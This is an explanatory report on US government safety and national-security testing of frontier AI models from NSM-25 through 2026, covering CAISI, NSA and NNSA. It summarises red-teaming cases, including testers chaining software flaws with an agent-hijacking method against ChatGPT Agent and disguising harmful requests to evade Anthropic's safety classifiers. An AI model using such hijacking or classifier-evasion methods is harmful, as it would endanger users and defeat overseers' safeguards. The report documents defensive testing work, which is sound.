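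Under the same clause, if any agency decided that a model could be used to do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do about it. The developer did not have to follow the advice. It also did not have to supply the model, since Biden made the tests voluntary, including the classified ones.

### The security agencies' share

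Clause (f) deals with cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had to develop the ability to run rapid, systematic, classified tests of whether models can detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up cyber operations. Listing the hacking tasks a model can complete would not be enough to measure this, because a skilled attacker might complete them just as quickly without it.

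The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, had to "seek to develop" a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks, a slightly softer instruction than the NSA's. Biden wanted more than the red-teaming that NNSA staff were already doing with Claude. The programme was to include:

- facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats;
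- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface for human red-teamers;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

The last item covered the government's own models, proprietary models, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NNSA needs the company's agreement to test a proprietary model, but it can test an open-weight model, whether Chinese or American, without asking the developer.

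Biden also required the Energy Department to complete its initial evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear risks within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level. The limit applies regardless of the public release date and doesn't cover the time a company takes to deliver the model. If a company releases a model on 1 March and gets a copy onto NNSA's classified network on 1 June, an evaluation that finishes on 1 July is on time, although the public will have been using the model for four months.

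NNSA had to test models roughly as they arrived and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or other changes that might improve their performance. A foreign weapons programme that stole a model's weights could fine-tune the model on the programme's own technical reports, and a tester who only asked the original model questions would underestimate how much the fine-tuned version could help. For NNSA to fine-tune a model, the developer has to provide either the weights or some other way to change it.

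The department's yearly assessment for the president had to cover whether corrective action was needed, including action to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Evidently the drafters thought a commercial model might reveal nuclear secrets. Section 3.3 does not specify what would happen to the developer of such a model. But the Act is legally binding, so such a finding could put more pressure on a company than anything else in a voluntary testing scheme.

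Clause (g), on chemical and biological weapons, is much more tentative. It required the government to "advance" classified evaluations, but the concrete duties were to plan them. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap on the scope, scale and priority of future tests, and the Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with facilities that could run them. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help interpret the results.

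The roadmap also had to address how to keep others from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. The United States has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and a secret government project to measure how well an AI model helps make a pathogen more dangerous could look much like a weapons project from outside. Officials could reassure other countries by publishing the methods, but this would reveal the information that the secrecy protects. Cyber tests raise less of a problem because no comparable treaty bans cyber weapons.

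The remaining clauses, (h) and (i), order research on AI safety and a review of how agencies protect secrets. The review was partly a response to AI systems that can extract hidden information from redacted documents.

| Body | Risks | Secrecy of the tests | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy and others, but not nuclear | Unclassified | The developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies; a yearly report to the president |
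| NSA | Offensive cyber | Classified | The institute, within 30 days |
| Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Nuclear and radiological | Classified and unclassified | The institute, within 30 days; a yearly assessment to the president |
| Energy and Homeland Security Departments, with the institute | Chemical and biological | Classified tests, at the planning stage | The national security adviser gets the roadmap; the institute gets any test results within 30 days |

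Cyber, chemical and biological risks each have an unclassified and a classified testing programme, either running or planned. Nuclear risk is the only one for which a single agency leads both kinds of testing.

The table covers only the memorandum's public text. Section 1, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024), mentions a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues" but names only one of them, countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex may contain further instructions on testing, such as which foreign models to examine, so the public text may not show the full division of labour.

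### How results were to pass between agencies

Any agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing. The usual protections for classified information still applied, so an agency might have to share very little.

For example, the NSA might finish a test on 1 March and find that a model can break into a type of industrial control system through a flaw that the NSA keeps secret. The institute should then have the result by 31 March. If someone there has the right clearance and needs the details for their work, the NSA can send a full report. Otherwise it might tell the institute in one sentence that the model is more capable than expected against industrial systems. The institute would then have to persuade the developer to act on that sentence without being able to answer obvious follow-up questions.

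The institute had to give feedback on the risks it found to the national security adviser, the developers and, where appropriate, other agencies, but there was no fixed timetable for this. In its yearly report to the president, it had to summarise the tests it had carried out or received, and say whether it thought developers needed to reduce any risks, how well any measures had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. Biden did not require the institute, the NSA or the Energy Department to publish any of this.

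Section 3.3 gives foreign governments no right to results either. It doesn't stop the institute from sharing unclassified results, and the institute was working closely with UK AISI at the time. Elsewhere in NSM-25, Biden told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on using AI, taking into account "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners". So officials knew that secrecy might hinder cooperation. But this instruction is about the agencies' own use of AI, and it didn't require them to remove the barriers.

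### The deadlines, and what happened to them

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after he signed NSM-25. The shortest deadline for testing was 120 days, so all of them fell under President Trump:

| Deadline | Days from signing | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | The NSA's capability for classified cyber tests; NNSA's for nuclear and radiological tests |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | The institute's tests of at least two models, its guidance and its benchmarks; the Energy Department's first nuclear evaluation |
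| 22 May 2025 | 210 | The roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | The first yearly reports from the institute and the Energy Department; the chemical and biological pilot project |

After the November election, Covington wrote that it was unclear whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for such a memorandum, but left NSM-25 in force for more than a year afterward, so its deadlines still formally applied.

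The institute clearly tested one model in time, OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering and was released on 5 December 2024. NIST reported that the American and British institutes had tested o1 before its release and given OpenAI their findings. They compared it with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. These tests covered most of what Biden asked for, but had no separate category for malicious behaviour without human direction. OpenAI confirmed in its report on o1 that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their results.

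It is less clear which model counts as the second. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a candidate, but Anthropic released it two days before Biden signed NSM-25. According to Anthropic, the institute also tested the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 before that model's release in May 2025. The release came a month after the deadline, so some of this testing may have been early enough, but it covered Anthropic's defences, while Biden had asked about models' capabilities. The institute could have met its duty with o1 alone, because it only had to "pursue" two tests and the duty was subject to companies' cooperation.

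NNSA had a head start on its deadlines because its pilot with Claude ran until February 2025, when its new testing capability was due. The pilot suggests that NNSA could run classified nuclear tests by the deadline, but it does not show that NNSA had automated them, or that it could fine-tune a model and finish within 30 days. To use all 30 days and still complete its first evaluation by 22 April, NNSA would have needed the model by 23 March.

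The NSA could have met its deadline without the public noticing, because it had to build a classified capability and share results with the institute, and neither requires an announcement. Trump ordered a classified cyber benchmark in June 2026, sixteen months after the NSA's capability was due. The order might mean that the NSA had not built much by then, or that it had built something useful and the White House wanted to make it formal. The two yearly reports to the president would probably settle the question for both agencies, but if anyone wrote them, they went to the national security adviser.

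### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed NSM-25, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute presented TRAINS as a way to put the memorandum into practice. Section 3.3 of the memorandum requires the agencies to coordinate but doesn't ask for a taskforce.

The institute chairs the group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

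- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the main government agency for medical research.

The version of the announcement on the Energy Department's website, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names the laboratories: the three that do NNSA's weapons research, plus Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

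The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Section 3.3 does not list the last of these among its risks. Members contribute experts and equipment, and work together to develop new tests, red-team models and assess risks.

Typically, a developer gives the institute a model under their agreement. NIST explained in May 2026 that experts from other agencies may then take part in the evaluation, and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate agreement with each expert's employer. There is no public information on how the institute picks the experts or whether a developer can refuse one. The need-to-know rule still applies to taskforce members, so a biologist from the National Institutes of Health can help test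 a model for biological risks without seeing NNSA's weapon-design questions.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent two people to the TRAINS taskforce: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the lab's investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment and determine whether people could use them for harmful activities (PNNL, 2024). Hodas expected the work to show which safeguards new models might need. Neither described the work as classified, and much of what TRAINS members do may be unclassified.

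These arrangements were in doubt from the start. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump wanted to repeal the executive order under which Biden's administration had set up the institute. The taskforce survived the repeal and the institute's change of name. NIST has since updated its original announcement to say that more than 10 agencies were participating as of May 2026.

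The size of this increase depends on what NIST counts as an agency. The original announcement mentions experts from six bodies: the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By that count, membership has at least nearly doubled. But CISA and the Pentagon's AI office were also founding members, which brings the starting number to eight. NIST does not name the newcomers or say how many people each agency sends. A larger membership is weak evidence of more testing, because an agency can join and just send someone to a meeting every few months.

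### One civilian contact or several security agencies

A single contact saves developers and agencies a lot of duplicated work. Without one, a company about to release a model might get requests from the NSA, NNSA and Homeland Security in the same month. Each would want a different version of the model and have its own rules on what it could tell the company. A small developer might agree to the first request and ignore the rest. With a single contact, the company can negotiate one agreement and deliver one set of models, and the agencies can share access.

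A civilian body can also publish more and work more easily with foreigners. The institute published findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested that model and o1 alongside the British. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that when the White House restricted the institute's successor in June 2026, analysts expected it to stop sharing findings with the public and outside researchers if security agencies gained more control.

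Developers may also trust a civilian contact more. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, often by hacking computers. A company might hesitate to give it a model without safeguards, or a list of ways to get past them, because the NSA could use either in its own operations. Clause (d) separates tests for safety from tests for use, but a company cannot check that a secret agency keeps them separate. OpenAI was among the companies that talked to officials in 2026 about preserving the civilian centre's power.

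The case for direct contact is that the people who understand a secret finding should explain it themselves. NNSA and Anthropic worked this way on the nuclear classifier. If the institute had carried messages between them, each round of testing and adjustment would have taken longer, and its staff could have added little on the nuclear questions. Speed matters even more in cyber testing, because a newly discovered flaw may be dangerous for only the few weeks before people patch their systems.

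Security agencies also know more about actual threats. An intelligence agency may know that a group is trying to attack water systems and where it keeps getting stuck. It can then test whether a model would get the group past that point, while a civilian tester has to guess which skills matter. In 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for security considerations to play a bigger role in evaluating models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned instead that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, no matter who ran the tests.

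Civilian status also does not guarantee openness. The centre was still part of the Commerce Department in November 2026, but by then it had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The arguments for a civilian contact are strongest for agreements, model delivery and unclassified results, while secret findings are the best argument for direct contact. NSM-25 allowed both, because Biden made the institute the "primary" contact and not the only one, so NNSA could keep talking to Anthropic. The arrangement was weakest when the institute had to warn developers about dangerous models. Its own testing was unclassified, and it could explain a secret warning only if some of its staff had the clearances to read the evidence.

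## January 2025 to May 2026: the civilian testing centre takes on classified work

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the order's requirements that the Energy Department build testing tools and that developers report on their most powerful models.

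NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI, was not on the list. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, perhaps because the adviser recommended keeping it or because nobody got round to replacing it. The AI Safety Institute, the NSA and NNSA therefore kept their written instructions to test models.

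### A new name for much the same job

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Despite this criticism, CAISI's tasks were much the same as those Biden had given the institute. It would be industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

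The risks CAISI was meant to look for changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's list had also included autonomy, and he had let the institute consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Lutnick added foreign models to CAISI's work, asking it to assess how capable they are, how widely people have adopted them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that an outsider can trigger). He also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is awkward because CAISI tests models alongside a foreign government's institute.

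In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* made evaluating frontier models a national aim. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduced the relevant passage with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan recommended that:

- CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
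- CAISI and the security agencies look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems;
- CAISI, the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies recruit leading AI researchers;
- CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions build national-security tests and keep them up to date.

The plan argued that because American developers are ahead, the dangers in American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, a test of Claude is also a forecast of what a later Chinese model will be able to do, which is useful even if Anthropic's safeguards prevent all misuse of Claude itself.

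The first recommendation fits poorly with NSM-25, in which Biden left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. But the plan only made recommendations and did not amend the memorandum, so NNSA presumably kept its lead on nuclear tests. The plan also did not specify whether the evaluations should be classified.

Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, wrote that it had at first been unclear whether the centre would survive the new administration. He hoped the plan would help it recruit staff and work with industry. Congress had still not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the White House, which had confirmed them, could also take them away.

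### How an evaluation runs

Once a developer agrees to take part, CAISI may test what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or whether an attacker could take over the product built around it. Each test requires a different version of the model.

To find out what a model can do, testers usually need its safeguards turned off. In a hypothetical test, CAISI gives two models the same 100 hacking tasks. With safeguards on, each model refuses nearly all of them and completes 3, but with safeguards off, the first completes 70 and the second 20. The public versions look equally safe, but someone who gets around the first model's safeguards gains a far better hacking assistant. The government would also want to know the first model's full capability in case a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, since a thief can train the model to stop refusing.

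In the other two kinds of test, the testers attack the protections, so the protections have to be on. The testers can practise on an unprotected version first, as Anthropic's did.

CAISI's staff specialize mainly in machine learning and cybersecurity. For other subjects, such as chemical weapons, the centre can bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Two company posts of 12 September 2025 are the best public accounts of what happens once testing begins. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year. In July 2025 OpenAI and CAISI tried a new kind of test, searching for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user.

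CAISI received early access to the product and used it to learn how the system worked. It then attacked the version OpenAI had released to the public. The team found two previously unknown flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further analysis, the team got past those protections by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

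CAISI could help this quickly because it had no secrets to protect and could tell OpenAI exactly what it had done. The case also shows a limit of early access, because CAISI found the flaws in the released product and the public was using ChatGPT Agent while it was vulnerable.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of the classifiers that protect its models, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Many of the weaknesses the testers found were ways to disguise a harmful request so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic patched some individually, but one was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day during the most intense periods. It concluded that a long collaboration finds more complex problems than a single evaluation.

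Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" with most of these discoveries but does not say which government they worked for, so CAISI's share is unclear. OpenAI describes CAISI's work separately from the British institute's. It says it gave the British institute "helpful-only" models for work on biological safeguards, but does not say which versions CAISI used for its capability tests.

Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) welcomed the posts, but it gave no findings of its own and referred readers to the companies' websites. Much of what the public knows about these evaluations therefore comes from the companies being tested, which choose what to report. Both posts describe problems that the company later fixed. Neither gives a score for a dangerous capability or mentions delaying a release because of a result. The posts also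 don't describe any of the work as classified, and their level of detail suggests that the work they cover was not.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), in which a US senator asks the White House to let the centre keep publishing, cites the centre's public evaluations of DeepSeek's open-weight models from September 2025 and May 2026.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

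On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails to beat China. Officials had become worried about what powerful models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, could do in cyberattacks.

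The three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements dated from August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated those two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It is not clear what changed, or whether the statement that "these agreements" support testing in classified environments applies to all five companies or only to the three new ones.

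According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024. Some may have been much smaller than others, since NIST mentions tests before release, assessments after release and "other research" just before giving the total. Several could concern the same model, as when a developer submits an early version and then a nearly finished one. NIST doesn't break the total down by company, type of risk or whether the work was secret.

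Some of the 40 covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *After Mythos* that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. A government that waits for the release may therefore learn about a dangerous capability months late, or never. Testing of these internal models is "voluntary and uneven", according to IAPS, so CAISI sees the ones that developers choose to show it.

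### Permission to test in secret, and evidence of it

An agreement that supports testing in classified environments could work in at least two ways. CAISI evaluators with security clearances could run the classified tests themselves, or CAISI could obtain the model and arrange for NNSA or the NSA to test it on a secure network. The testing agency would then report the result to CAISI, as NSM-25 required. The second arrangement fits the official documents better, since both Biden and Lutnick told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations.

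CAISI may also have lacked the facilities to do much alone. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own highly secure computing cluster and formal access to the Energy and Defense Departments' secure rooms and computers for Top Secret work. This suggests that CAISI did not already have all it needed.

The best public evidence that CAISI has done classified work predates the May agreements and concerns chemical and biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged CAISI and the national laboratories to continue their work on evaluations that use classified datasets to determine these risks, which it traces to a 2024 memorandum of understanding between the Commerce and Energy Departments. CSET mentions this work in a single sentence and doesn't identify the models, datasets or results. But it refers to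 work already under way, while the May announcement only describes what the agreements allow.

A tester can use a classified dataset without running the model on a classified network. If only the correct answers are secret, the tester can ask a model on the developer's servers unclassified questions, then carry the replies into a secure room and grade them there. The developer's engineers could see the questions but not the grades. If the questions are secret too, the model has to run on the secure network. CSET's description fits both methods, and the first needs much less equipment.

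There is no comparable evidence for the three companies that signed in May 2026, let alone a public confirmation like the one for NNSA and Claude.

### A new director and a missing page

The agreements came just after CAISI changed directors. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, for the job. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it, but was out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. The site cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

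The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department selected Fall, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and whether the department or the White House made the decision. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times supports the first account, reporting that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days into the job and that some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic.

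Overseeing tests of a former employer's models is an ordinary conflict of interest, and giving up shares does not entirely remove it. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the concern the *Post* reported was about Anthropic. For a developer deciding whether to hand over a model without safeguards, the episode was a sign that political disputes could affect the body doing the testing. Fall also left quickly, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months.

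The announcement of the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website on 11 May, six days after its release. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions. In June, the *Journal* reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI.

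The agreements remained public knowledge after the removal, because the press had already covered them and NIST had e-mailed the same text in a bulletin. There is no report that the White House cancelled them. A plausible explanation for the removal is that the announcement described CAISI as industry's primary contact for testing just as the White House was preparing to give other agencies a larger role. Some officials later complained to the *Journal* that the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A few weeks after the announcement, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

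### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

While CAISI was negotiating access to models for testing, the nuclear laboratories were putting OpenAI's models on a classified network for research. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three weapons laboratories share. NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, then ranked the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, was running the models by 28 August.

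Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies the model as o3. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5, earlier that month, so the weapons laboratories were already one generation behind the public when they announced the installation. This matters little for research, but a risk test of o3 might understate the capabilities already available to the public through GPT-5.

The stated purpose was to speed up national-security research. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists plutonium ageing and "biological threats guardrails" among the subjects. Plutonium in stored weapons changes over the decades, and the laboratories study this to judge whether the weapons still work. Using o3 for that work is ordinary research, not a risk test. "Biological threats guardrails" could mean using AI to help guard against dangerous pathogens, which is also ordinary research, or developing guardrails for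 AI models. To develop guardrails for models, the scientists would probably have to ask a model dangerous questions and see how it responds, which would amount to red-teaming on a classified network.

Los Alamos National Laboratory also reported in January 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI on projects that improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning. That work involved studying the models themselves, but it took place before Venado moved to the classified network, so it is not evidence that anyone tested OpenAI's models for danger on that network.

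Some of the daily research may come close to a risk test. OpenAI describes laboratory scientists trying its models on problems in their own fields, evaluating the responses and giving structured feedback. A weapons scientist who asked o3 about plutonium and recognised a correct answer that is not in the open literature would be doing what a cleared grader does. For a risk test, she would also need to ask whether the answer would help someone without her training, try the same question in several ways, and report the result to an official who could act on it. A scientist with a research deadline has little reason to do any of this.

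Los Alamos already had cleared experts, classified answers and a copy of an OpenAI model on a secure machine, the hardest things to assemble for a test of the model's nuclear knowledge. NNSA would still have needed OpenAI's consent to use the installed copy this way, and preferably a version with the refusals removed. There is no public record that it asked for either.

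## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos, the NSA and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Less than six weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had since labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By 19 April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview.

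### What changed officials' minds

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers had not known about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Government offices use much of the same software, so an attacker with such a model could threaten them as easily as a bank. The software's makers could check whether the reported flaws were real, so officials didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it.

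Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help US national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was a prominent critic of the company and had written the memo justifying the supply-chain label. In May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts.

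About 50 organisations had access to the model when the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Presumably they feared that more customers would leave less capacity for the government. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

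### Which agencies had access

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, and then gave some of them access.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using the model | Finding weaknesses in its own systems |
| CAISI | Reportedly had the model | Testing it |
| NASA | Reportedly starting to use it | Not public |
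| CISA | Briefed on the model, but had no access | None |

The NSA's red teams were authorised to use Claude Mythos through Glasswing, a programme that also served Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Axios, citing two sources, first reported the NSA's use of the model, and eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* describes its purpose. CAISI probably obtained the model through its existing testing agreement with Anthropic. Meanwhile, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let other agencies use it.

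Oddly, a large bank could use Mythos Preview to check its computers, but CISA, the agency that advises banks on cyber threats, could not. The administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

The NSA was mainly using Mythos Preview to test its own computers, not to assess whether the model was dangerous, but the work also showed what the model could do against well-defended networks. CAISI could test the model on practice targets, while the NSA could test it on real classified systems that outside testers are not allowed to see.

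### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports both Warner's account and a more cautious one from the Associated Press. An anonymous US official told the AP that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive and secure government systems during a testing exercise under Glasswing, though this does not mean anyone exploited them.

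The defence editor of *The Economist* gave a third account on X, citing a US official who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports this exchange.

Warner's statement is good evidence that Rudd told him something alarming, but it is second-hand. The officials who spoke to the AP and *The Economist* may have known more about the exercise, or may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. The red-teaming explanation does not fully contradict Warner, because red teams try to break into systems with the owner's permission, and Mythos may have helped them succeed.

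All three accounts are compatible with Mythos finding weaknesses in sensitive government systems during an authorised exercise. Only Warner's account supports the claims that it got into almost all classified systems and that it did so within hours. No public account gives the number of systems, the severity of the weaknesses, or what access the testers started with. That access matters because an outsider would first have to get into an isolated network.

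A model can find weaknesses in many more systems than it can break into. Suppose a red team uses a model to examine 20 systems and it finds a weakness in 18. In 12 of these, another protection stops anyone from using the weakness. In five more, an attacker would need to already have an account on the network. Only one lets an outsider in. An official could truthfully report that the model had found weaknesses in almost all the systems, and a listener could easily think it had broken into almost all of them.

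The 17 other weaknesses would still be worth fixing, because an attacker might get past the other protections, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. Even by the AP's cautious account, the NSA had good reason to want Mythos before a foreign intelligence service had something similar.

### How the Pentagon came to label Anthropic

Before the dispute, the Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

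The dispute started that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He made it formal on 3 March under two laws.

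NNSA quickly told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. This is the best public evidence that the classified nuclear tests of Claude stopped, at least for a time, although Lin does not mention the tests in her account of the orders.

### What the label forbids

In his announcement, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Neither law gave him that power. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets the Pentagon direct contractors to keep Anthropic's products out of work they do for it.

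Suppose a company writes logistics software for the army and booking software for a hotel chain. If the army's contracting officer orders the company in writing to remove Claude, it must stop using Claude for the logistics software but can keep using Claude for the booking software. Without such an order, the company does not have to remove anything, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

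The Pentagon's label does not bind the Commerce or Energy Departments. Trump's order covered them, but on 26 March Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of the California case. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the FASCSA label. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings left Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued. NNSA could therefore have resumed its tests, though there is no public confirmation that it did.

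### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

In a four-page memo of 2 March setting out the Pentagon's case, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions. He later explained that the company had suggested in a meeting that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the company told the Pentagon before the label was applied that it did not object to that use.

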